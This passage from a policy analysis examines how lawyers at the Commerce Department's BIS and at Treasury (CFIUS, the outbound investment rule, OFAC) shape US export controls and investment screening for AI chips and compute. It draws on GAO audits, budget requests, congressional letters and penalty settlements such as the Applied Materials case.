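OCC-IS advertised several attorney positions from March to July 2026. The Department of Commerce's *OCC-IS Career Opportunities* (2026) lists enforcement first among the duties. Attorneys represent BIS in administrative cases, in which the bureau accuses a company or person of violating the EAR and seeks a fine or a ban on exporting. They turn the agents' findings into charges, negotiate with the other side's lawyers and, if the case does not settle, present it to an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch. Under the EAR, the judge recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the political appointee who heads BIS, makes the final one.

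The attorneys also advise Bureau of Industry and Security special agents on detentions, searches, seizures and forfeitures. If agents want to hold a crate of servers at an airport, an attorney may have to tell them whether they have legal grounds and how long they can keep it. A mistake can mean returning the goods or losing evidence in a later prosecution. Agents made 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, almost four per working day combined, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. In criminal cases, OCC-IS attorneys assist Justice Department prosecutors, who may not know the details of chip classification.

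The notice lists most advice on licensing and rulemaking under "additional duties", which depend on the needs of the office and so aren't guaranteed. These include advising on proposed rules, pending legislation, license applications, answers to Congress and draft advisory opinions. An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a question about how the EAR applies, such as the 2009 opinion on cloud computing. For a lawyer who wants to influence who obtains compute, the additional duties may well matter more than the main ones.

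Much of the work has nothing to do with chips. The Department of Commerce lists import restrictions under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act first when it describes the office's work for BIS. BIS says it has opened more Section 232 investigations than it did under any earlier administration, leading to tariffs on goods such as timber, trucks and pharmaceuticals. The first ten criminal convictions in BIS's list for fiscal 2025 involve guns and drones for Mexico, stolen vehicles, a machine tool for Russia and an aircraft scheme linked to cocaine smuggling, among other things, but none involves AI chips.

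### A license application from filing to decision

Suppose the Taiwanese server maker in the earlier example applies to send its 1,000 H100s to Malaysia. A BIS licensing officer checks the application, and BIS normally refers it to the Departments of State, Energy and Defense (now called the Department of War). Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, denial or return without action. If they all agree, BIS records the decision.

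If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from all four discuss it. The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's chair, who decides after hearing their views. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose more senior members decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days. The clock can stop only in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

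The exporter's lawyer has the earliest chance to change the result. The lawyer can settle a licensing officer's doubts before they become a dispute by providing evidence about the Malaysian data center's owners, customers and security. A careless description of the end use can cause a dispute.

An OCC-IS attorney can affect the result of a review by interpreting the rule that governs it. For instance, an application can get case-by-case review or a presumption of denial depending on whether the company's "ultimate parent" is in China. The licensing officer may know the chip far better than the attorney, but would probably want legal advice about disputed ownership.

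Lawyers can also work on license conditions, which can, for example, forbid the buyer to resell the servers or require it to admit inspectors. Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, of seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS acknowledged doing so for five of the seven. BIS said the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given in three cases and did not apply to the transaction in two.

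BIS relied on a memorandum about standard license terms, which it had sent the other departments in 2014, to remove conditions from licenses. Defense officials said the memorandum didn't allow BIS to remove conditions on its own, and that it was unclear whether the other departments had ever agreed to it. They had learned of the removals only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones.

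BIS has a reasonable legal argument about the repeated assurances, because an exporter who gives a false assurance already violates the EAR. But an express condition is easier to enforce, and three departments had spent time negotiating it. The episode is good evidence that wording can change after everyone has agreed on it, but weaker evidence about the lawyers' role, since GAO does not say whether any of them advised BIS to make the changes.

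GAO also found that the departments did not always see the same information. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few officials outside BIS can use, and the Energy Department did not always know that a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS then shares more information. A count of denial recommendations would therefore exaggerate how often the other departments opposed a sale.

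If BIS intends to deny a license, the EAR requires it to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a response. The applicant can also appeal a denial within the Commerce Department. Legal argument matters most at these steps, which depend on BIS reaching a decision.

OCC-IS attorneys can't give each license application much attention. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025. If the office had 30 attorneys who did nothing else, each would have to review about a thousand a year. They must therefore concentrate on cases that someone else has identified as difficult. AI chips probably get a large share of their attention, since applications under the January 2026 policy on sales to China are few and complicated.

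### Staff and workload

BIS grew considerably before 2025, but its licensing division did not. According to GAO, BIS went from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Export Administration, the division that processes licenses and writes rules, went from 217 positions to 218, while Export Enforcement went from 171 to 247. Most of the growth, 104 positions, went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in US communications supply chains.

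The number of license applications that BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 to 174 per Export Administration position. The comparison is crude because many people in the division do other work, but the same number of staff probably could not give each application as much care as before. Some tasks did shrink, and requests to classify products, for example, fell by about a third.

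GAO could not establish how many people BIS needs. The bureau last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. In March 2024, the bureau wrote a new staffing assessment with help from the chief counsel's office. It told GAO that a staffing model had produced the numbers, but did not include the model in the material it gave GAO. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to plan further ahead.

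At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions, about 9 percent, were vacant. Staffing since then is less certain. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and linked the loss to delays at BIS. But that figure covers the whole department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. Warren evidently had no figure for BIS, because she asked in the letter how many BIS employees had left since January 20, 2025.

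The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports "significant personnel turnover" at BIS. BIS says it greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026. Both can be true if experienced licensing officials left while new enforcement agents arrived. Total headcount would then not show the loss of licensing experience, which matters most to license applicants.

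### How long licenses take

Warren's letter compares an average processing time of 38 days in 2023 with 62 days in 2025, both BIS figures. Most of that increase happened before the Trump administration took office. The average for calendar 2024 was already 60 days, according to BIS's report for fiscal 2025. It rose by only two more days in 2025, a year in which a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews at Commerce and the other departments.

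The average is a poor measure of the backlog, however, because it covers only the applications that BIS finished. If BIS decided 80 of 100 applications in 50 days each and left the other 20 untouched for a year, it would still report an average of 50 days. BIS defends its 62-day average as well below the 90-day legal limit, but that limit applies to each application, and many could take far longer than the average.

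Companies report this pattern. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In its survey, 56 percent of companies said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent believed BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies. The council represents companies that do business in China, and those with stalled applications had the most reason to respond. CSIS also found processing times much longer than the official average, but cautioned that its sample was skewed toward semiconductor exports.

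Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to sell even to close allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The article describes this as double the average for fiscal 2023, but it is only about a quarter longer than the 60-day average for 2024.

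The number of applications BIS processed fell by about 20 percent from 2023 to 2025. The 43-day shutdown accounts for at most three-fifths of the fall. If BIS had stopped completely for those 43 days and otherwise worked at its 2023 rate, it would have processed about 33,500 applications, 3,000 more than it did. Companies may also have filed fewer applications. Warren asked BIS how many it had received, and without that number it's impossible to say how much of the fall was due to slower work.

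BIS also argues that fewer approvals show better judgment. It accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and granting over 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei. BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, a drop of more than 95 percent even after adjusting for the shorter period. That drop supports the claim that BIS became stricter toward listed companies, but it doesn't explain why a routine sale to Canada took more than two months.

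Some members of Congress have proposed a law on license administration that would, among other things, form technical advisory committees, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

### The pause in Entity List additions

BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote on July 29, 2026 that it had added none since October 9, 2025, but in the same letter she asked why BIS had made "only four additions" in 2026. The second statement is most likely a slip, since she also wrote that BIS had published four *Federal Register* notices that year. The annual report is consistent with a pause that began in October, but it cannot confirm one because it lists rule changes only through September 30.

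A staff shortage is unlikely to have caused a complete stop. The committee that makes additions needs specific facts about each company, and gathering them takes time, so losing staff should have slowed the work gradually. The timing suggests a political decision, because the pause began a month before BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce with China. Warren also cites news reports that the administration had held back more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, officials had done the work and their superiors chose not to use it.

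For AI chips, the pause matters mainly where the headquarters test is hard to apply. A front company outside China may not appear Chinese in its paperwork, and listing it by name would warn every seller.

The department defends itself against critics mainly by citing its enforcement record. Two weeks before Warren's letter, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). By BIS's count, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. Penalty totals are a poor measure of the volume of work, though, because one settlement can dominate them. Cadence Design Systems alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025.

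Former officials dispute even this part of the record. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that some of them alleged "chaos", micromanagement and failure to act on evidence of chip smuggling. They may have grievances against the agency, but they are among the few people who can describe decisions that produced no public record.

### The budget request and Congress

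The administration has twice asked Congress to enlarge the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For fiscal 2026 it requested $303 million and 830 positions, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress provided $235 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions.

Most of the new positions would go to enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who would advise on licenses and testify in criminal trials. The title of another law firm's note, Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, reflects the complaint that the money would do little for licensing. The engineers would help somewhat, but an exporter with a stalled application has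 no obvious reason to expect a faster answer.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties in 2025 totaled $324 million, about twice the $152 million cost of the agents and their support staff. But most of that total came from a few large cases, and another 290 agents might not find more of them. Fines are also a strange way to judge an export control agency, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect none.

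Proposals in both the House and Senate would give BIS a large budget increase. On May 13, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a bill (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026) that would give BIS the full $450 million, $215 million above the 2026 level (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*). The same bill would cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by almost 9 percent. A Senate draft dated November 12 would give BIS $414,189,000 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

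As of the end of November, neither had become law. A temporary measure funds the government until December 11, and Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another, lasting until February or March, was the most likely outcome. Temporary measures usually hold agencies at existing funding levels, so BIS would probably have to wait until spring for the money to hire most of the new staff. If Congress passes nothing by the deadline, a shutdown could slow licensing, as the one in late 2025 did.

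### Scarce staff and central decisions

These figures suggest that each lawyer counts for more because BIS has so much work and so few people. The increase in applications per licensing position and the budget request both support this. Export Enforcement had 247 positions of all kinds in fiscal 2024, and the 290 additional agents requested would more than double that number. Attorneys would then have more searches to approve, more charges to draft and more prosecutors to brief. If OCC-IS did not grow at the same rate, its attorneys would have to choose which cases to pursue quickly and which to leave, and an additional attorney could let the office bring a case that would otherwise lapse.

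But most of the evidence concerns a shortage of licensing staff and agents. OCC-IS belongs to the department's Office of the General Counsel, and none of the BIS divisions in GAO's count is a legal office. A lawyer can't easily replace a missing engineer or persuade another department to answer sooner. Lawyers might fill some of the 57 positions for leads and prosecutions, which would reduce the shortage. The vacancy notice shows that OCC-IS wanted several attorneys at once, but an office may advertise for months because it is growing, people keep leaving, or hiring is slow.

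Lawyers may instead count for less when a few senior people make the decisions. Warren cites reports that Kessler was stalling applications to review large quantities of related documents, and she asks in her letter whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were still meeting regularly. These are allegations from a political opponent, based largely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, an attorney's advice matters only when it reaches Kessler, and the other departments have lost the meetings at which they could object.

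Licensing delays limit what lawyers can do, even if nobody intends that. When BIS denies an application, the exporter receives reasons and a chance to respond. If the application sits for a year instead, the exporter receives neither, so its lawyer has no decision to challenge, and the sale may fail because the buyer finds another supplier. In January 2026, a carefully worded BIS rule opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Three months later, Lutnick told senators that none had yet been sold there, though the licensing process may not have been the only reason.

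Centralization increases the influence of the few lawyers whom the under secretary consults. Kessler is also a trade lawyer, but he exercises power as a political appointee, which is a different and usually shorter career than a staff attorney's.

Scarcity probably gives OCC-IS attorneys more influence in enforcement, where agents have many cases and need advice at once. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 suggests this was not true of licensing, where the most important decisions about chips seem to have depended on a few officials. An extra attorney would not have removed that bottleneck. A future under secretary could change this quickly by delegating more, without any change in the law or the budget.

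Delay also moves some work to the private sector. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the department has been engaging less with industry while it emphasizes enforcement. But BIS reports that its exporter services office answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, an increase of 4,755. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion about the rules. Either way, a company that cannot get a timely answer from BIS has more reason to ask its own lawyers and act on their advice.

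### Missing figures

The most important missing figure is the number of OCC-IS attorneys. It does not appear in the department's vacancy notice, the department's description of the office, or GAO's staffing totals. An office of 20 would imply a very different amount of influence for each attorney than an office of 80. It would also help to know how many of the attorneys work on chips and how long they stay.

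The main gap for BIS is the number of people who have left each division since January 2025. Licensing data would be more useful if BIS published the number of applications it receives, the number still pending, and the share that take more than 90 days. Separate figures for AI chips would show whether the official average applies to them.

A 2025 law requires BIS to report each year to congressional committees on end-use checks and on certain license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Congress may therefore learn more than the public does. ECRA generally keeps information about individual applications confidential, and attorney-client privilege usually protects legal advice about them. If an OCC-IS attorney changed the outcome of a major chip license, public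 records would probably not show it.

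## What Treasury's rules and case records show about sanctions and investment screening

Besides its part in the November 2026 chip rule, the Treasury Department has three ways to act on the money behind chip exports, which it does not license. It chairs CFIUS, the committee that can stop a foreign investor from buying an American chip company. Its outbound investment rule restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. And OFAC, its sanctions office, can cut a company off from the US financial system.

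### Foreign money coming in

CFIUS consists of nine departments and White House offices. It reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of a US business, along with some smaller investments in sensitive companies. Most filings are voluntary. Investors file because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS and the president will not normally reopen it. CFIUS's power to call in an unfiled deal for review does not expire (HSF Kramer, 2026).

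Export law helps determine which CFIUS filings are mandatory. CFIUS rules define "critical technologies" largely by reference to the EAR, and the definition includes items that BIS controls for regional stability, such as 3A090 chips. A foreign investor in an American chip designer may therefore have to file before the deal closes, depending partly on how an export lawyer classified the company's chips.

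Lawyers for the two sides can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 days. If it finds a risk that other laws do not address, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the companies accept security conditions. If no conditions would be enough, the parties can abandon the deal or CFIUS can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

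Ninety days is often too short for companies to consider CFIUS's terms. In 2025, according to the committee, companies withdrew 61 of their 207 notices and refiled 51 of those, which restarts the clock. Most withdrew because they wanted more time to consider the terms after hearing that their deal posed a security risk.

CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, for a total of 347 filings. It investigated 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after reaching a mitigation agreement or issuing an order. Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or because the companies rejected the ones it proposed. The president prohibited two other deals.

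Companies refiled 37 notices within the year, so the 207 notices represent at most 170 separate deals. The 15 mitigated cases are therefore about 7 percent of notices but closer to 9 percent of deals. Refiling also makes trends by industry hard to read, because a few difficult deals could account for several notices each. Notices involving US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from 4 in 2024 to 17 in 2025, but there had been 16 in 2023. Only six notices in 2025 involved companies that provide computing infrastructure, such as data centers and web hosting.

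CFIUS still cleared most deals without mitigation, while the number it effectively blocked rose slightly (Clifford Chance, 2026). Mitigation fell by several measures. Pillsbury (2026) attributes this partly to gaps in government funding and says that fewer agreements also fit the administration's policy of speeding up investment.

### One deal from filing to agreement

CFIUS does not name the companies that sign mitigation agreements, so the fullest public example comes from the steel industry. Its annual report mentions a deal filed in 2024 that a president prohibited in 2025 and that received a mitigation agreement after a new review. The description fits Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel.

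The Japanese company agreed to the purchase in December 2023. The parties withdrew and refiled their notice in September 2024. In December the committee could not agree and referred the deal to President Biden, who prohibited it on January 3, 2025. The companies sued, and in April President Trump ordered CFIUS to start its review over. In June he allowed the deal on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. They promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh, and the US government received a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

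The buyer and the steel mills were the same in June as in January, so the case supports the view that political leaders make the main decision. But the president's approval depended on a signed agreement, and lawyers had to decide which corporate acts would need government consent, who would give it, and what would happen if the company broke its promises.

An agreement covering a chip designer or data center operator could affect computing power more directly. Conditions CFIUS imposed in 2025 included limits on sharing intellectual property, separate computer networks, requirements to keep facilities in the United States, and approval of any increase in the investor's stake. At a data center, a condition that only authorized people may access certain systems could determine who can use the chips.

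Enforcing these terms takes years. At the end of 2025, the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. At that rate, they would need almost six years to make one visit for each, although they also rely on company reports, outside auditors and monitors.

### A chip deal undone after closing

The 2025 figures also omit the names of the parties to the two prohibited deals, but a president has to publicly announce orders prohibiting deals. The dates fit orders against Suirui, a Chinese company that bought the American display company Jupiter Systems in 2020, and HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen. In 2024 HieFo paid about $3 million for Emcore's chip business, including a factory that makes indium phosphide chips. Data centers use these chips in fiber-optic links to convert electrical signals into light and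 back. On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell what it had bought within 180 days.

The order required HieFo to find a buyer for the factory and its know-how, which it had previously owned subject only to any interim conditions CFIUS had set. The deal's low price shows that CFIUS does not judge deals by their size. But an optical component is very different from an AI processor, and nothing public suggests that the order changed how much computing power anyone in China could obtain.

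CFIUS searches commercial databases, news reports, tips and classified material for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The lawyers and case officers who narrow that list have considerable discretion, since a deal they pass over will probably get no review.

### American money going to China

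The outbound rule took effect on January 2, 2025. The government is concerned about both the money American investors provide and the other help they bring. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed replacement for the rule, refers to the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed. For example, a well-connected venture capital fund can help a startup hire engineers, find customers and raise its next round.

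The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to US persons, including American citizens wherever they live. It prohibits some investments in Chinese companies unless the investor has an exemption. Others are notifiable, meaning the investor may make them but must report them within 30 days of closing. The rule does not restrict other investments or require investors to report them.

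For AI, the category depends on a system's purpose and how much computation was used to train it. An investment is prohibited if the company develops a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Below those thresholds, it is notifiable if training used more than 10^23 operations. An investment can also be prohibited, regardless of training computation, if the system is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and it can be notifiable if the system is meant for cybersecurity or controlling robots.

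At 40 percent of their peak rate, 759 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in about four days and 10^25 in a little over a year. The lower limit therefore covers almost any company that trains a serious language model. The upper limit is a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which BIS's repealed control on model weights began.

The outbound investment rule takes some of its chip criteria from the EAR. It prohibits investment in a company that designs a chip meeting the performance limits in 3A090.a, makes logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, or produces chip-design software. Investors must notify Treasury when they invest in companies that design, make or package less advanced chips. Those investments become prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or certain other government lists, so a Commerce decision about exports can also end a company's access to American venture capital.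 The pause in Entity List additions since October 2025 has weakened this part of the rule too.

### A fund's decision

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $20 million for 8 percent of a company in Hangzhou that sells language models. The company has its headquarters in China and the fund is buying equity, so the remaining question is what the company develops.

The fund's lawyer can estimate the training computation with a standard approximation, which multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and the number of tokens (pieces of training text). For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the investment would be notifiable. The table shows how the investment's treatment changes with the company's largest model, assuming the model has an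 ordinary commercial purpose.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Free | Prohibited |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If the company sells the 70-billion-parameter model and is still designing the larger one, the lawyer has to decide whether it already "develops" a prohibited system, which is harder than the arithmetic. The definition of "develop" includes design, which suggests that it does, but the threshold refers to a system that "is trained", which suggests that it doesn't until training passes the limit. A cautious lawyer would ask for the company's training plans and a promise not to cross the limit while the fund is an investor, and might still advise against the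 deal.

The rule can also cover a company that trains nothing from scratch, because substantially modifying somebody else's model counts as development. Fine-tuning is exempt only when it is strictly for the company's own non-commercial use. A ten-person startup that modifies and resells a very large open-weight model might therefore be off limits to investors, while a bigger company that trains its own small model is not.

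The fund also has to ask questions, because knowledge under the outbound rule includes "reason to know", which Treasury judges by what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have found. This is closer to a negligence standard than the "high probability" test in export cases. If the Hangzhou company will not reveal how it trained its model, its refusal is a warning sign. A fund that learns the relevant facts only after closing has 30 days to report them, and Treasury can still find that it should have known earlier.

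### The 2025 statute and its unfinished rules

The outbound program began with an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the fiscal 2026 defense act signed on December 18, 2025. Pillsbury notes that Treasury has 450 days to issue regulations, so the deadline is March 13, 2027.

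Treasury proposed changes to its outbound investment rule on October 22, 2026. The proposal would add Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology to the technologies covered. The current rule stays in force until the new one is ready, and the changes would not apply to past investments, according to Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

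Treasury's proposed outbound investment rules would drop the training thresholds, which is their largest change for AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that Americans could not invest in a covered company that develops any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. According to Rhodium, AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models.

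A threshold based on training computation does miss gains from better methods and from computation used after training. But the flat ban would treat a company that predicts crop yields like one that trains frontier models. Most of the added restriction would fall on smaller companies, because frontier developers' largest models probably exceed 10^25 operations already.

Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The rule would also prohibit any notifiable deal whose target is on the Pentagon's 1260H List of Chinese military companies, so the outbound program would depend less on Commerce keeping the Entity List up to date.

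Benchmark Capital's 2025 investment in Manus shows why Treasury wants new definitions. Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, sells an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for a user. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, partly because Manus had built its product on other companies' models. Manus then moved its legal home to Singapore, and Rhodium Group writes that Treasury struggled to justify its review.

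Both arguments would be much weaker under the proposal. Agent software would count as an AI system, and a company's "principal place of business" would include the place where it mainly operates, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. The definition would also cover companies whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract. A fund's lawyer would have to find out where the engineers work and who directs management, but would no longer need to estimate training computation.

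The current rule requires Americans who run foreign companies to stay out of decisions on prohibited deals. The proposal would also require them to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct.

Unlike BIS with its chip rules, Treasury published a proposal before acting, so outside lawyers have a better chance to change the wording than they had with the November chip rule. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, which leaves Treasury 96 days to read them and finish the rule. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes two other features of the statute that could help investors: a confidential process for asking Treasury about a planned deal, and an optional public database of covered companies.

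U.S. Treasury received around 100 notifications under its outbound investment rule in about 21 months, or roughly five a month. The rule may have deterred investors, few may have wanted to invest in Chinese AI anyway, or some may not have reported their investments. Treasury says it has been watching for potentially prohibited or unreported investments, but the number of such investments can't be determined from the number of notifications.

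### Sanctions

OFAC's main sanctions list names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). When OFAC adds a company to the list, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and stop dealing with it. The same applies automatically to any business in which listed parties own a stake of at least 50 percent. OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a violator who did not know the other party was listed.

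An Entity List entry is narrower. It restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR, but the listed company can keep its American bank account, sell to American customers and pay an American law firm. The entry also does not automatically cover subsidiaries while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

Treasury's milder list, for Chinese military-industrial companies, bars Americans from buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities but allows other business with them. In 2021 the Biden administration listed the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu. An American company may still sell these firms uncontrolled goods, and BIS decides whether they can have controlled ones.

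OFAC has used the stronger measure, SDN designation, against Russian organizations. It designated Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, in March 2022 and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization that used generative AI tools on its own server to produce election disinformation, at the end of 2024. Blocking Huawei or SMIC this way would disrupt banks and customers far beyond China and invite retaliation, which may explain why the government has not done it.

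Sanctions lawyers assemble the evidence for a designation, write licenses that permit otherwise forbidden dealings, and handle requests for removal. Their written record matters more than at BIS, because a company can challenge an OFAC designation under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, but in a related case in March 2021, a federal judge found the Defense Department's evidence inadequate and blocked a listing that would have triggered a ban on American investment in the phone maker Xiaomi. Two months later, the government agreed to remove the company.

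### Reach over computing power

Export licensing can directly determine whether 1,000 chips reach a data center, while CFIUS can affect computing power only when a foreign investor buys into a US business. CFIUS could stop a Chinese company from buying a data center in Virginia or set conditions on access, but it would have no investment to review if the company only rented the chips inside.

The outbound rule does not take chips away from Chinese developers, and Chinese or Gulf investors may replace the American money. The rule may matter more for Chinese chipmakers. If export controls push Chinese customers toward domestic chip designers, a ban on American investment makes it harder for those designers to take advantage of the new demand, but only to the extent that they need American money or the advice that comes with it.

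An SDN designation has the widest reach of the three because it covers services. An American cloud company could not rent a designated firm computing power located anywhere, including in Virginia, where BIS's remote-access rule appears not to apply. No one would need to calculate TPP or identify an export. Treasury reportedly wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diversion, so officials appear to have at least considered sanctions in a chip case. But the government has to name each target, and a new company can replace a designated one until OFAC identifies it.

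In 2025 CFIUS handled about one filing for every 88 license applications that BIS processed, and the outbound office receives even fewer filings. A Treasury lawyer interested in compute would therefore see relatively few relevant cases. Drafting the outbound rule is probably the better opportunity at present, because one definition will apply to every American fund.

### What stays confidential

CFIUS must by law keep secret what the parties tell it and the fact that they filed, with limited exceptions. Public companies often tell shareholders that a deal needs clearance, but they rarely publish the full conditions. Congress receives a classified version of the annual report, which must disclose any recommendation that the president prohibit a deal. The public version omits the intelligence agencies' assessment of whether foreign governments or companies are coordinating purchases of critical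 technology, because CFIUS could not give a "meaningful summary" in unclassified form.

Notifications of outbound investments are even harder to study. Treasury has disclosed a rough total and the kinds of investors involved, but not which Chinese companies were involved, the amounts invested, or how many notifications concerned AI models. OFAC publishes the names of those it sanctions, usually with a short explanation, but not the cases it considered and dropped.

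The known cases are therefore mostly prohibitions and political fights. A lawyer who persuades a foreign investor to give up access to a chip company's designs may do more for security than one who helps block a $3 million purchase, but only the block becomes public. Any of the 15 notices that CFIUS cleared with mitigation in 2025 could have involved such a concession, but the published figures do not show whether any did.

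## What penalty settlements show about lawyers at chip and chip-equipment companies

Unlike CFIUS, BIS publishes its settlements. It sends the company a proposed charging letter, the two sides negotiate, and the final order describes what the company did, often quoting internal emails. Three recent orders, against Applied Materials, Cadence Design Systems and Robert Bosch, describe decisions that company lawyers and compliance staff made years before BIS brought a case. All three companies admitted the conduct, but BIS chose the evidence, and the companies' lawyers could negotiate the wording.

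None of the cases involves an AI processor. Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines, Cadence sold chip design tools, and Bosch sold sensors and car software that have little to do with computing power. But staff at an AI chip company apply the same rules and can make the same mistakes.

### Applied Materials and a test from the wrong law

Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It used to build the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them directly to customers, including the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In spring 2020, its Global Trade Group began preparing for possible restrictions on SMIC. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the group discussed a "dual-build" process. Workers would start building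 the modules in Gloucester, then ship them with the remaining parts to a company plant in South Korea to be completed. The finished equipment would then go to China.

On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, so sending it anything subject to the EAR now required a license. Applied Materials applied for licenses but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before BIS answered. It stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales. The first dual-build shipment left in March 2021, while the license applications were still pending.

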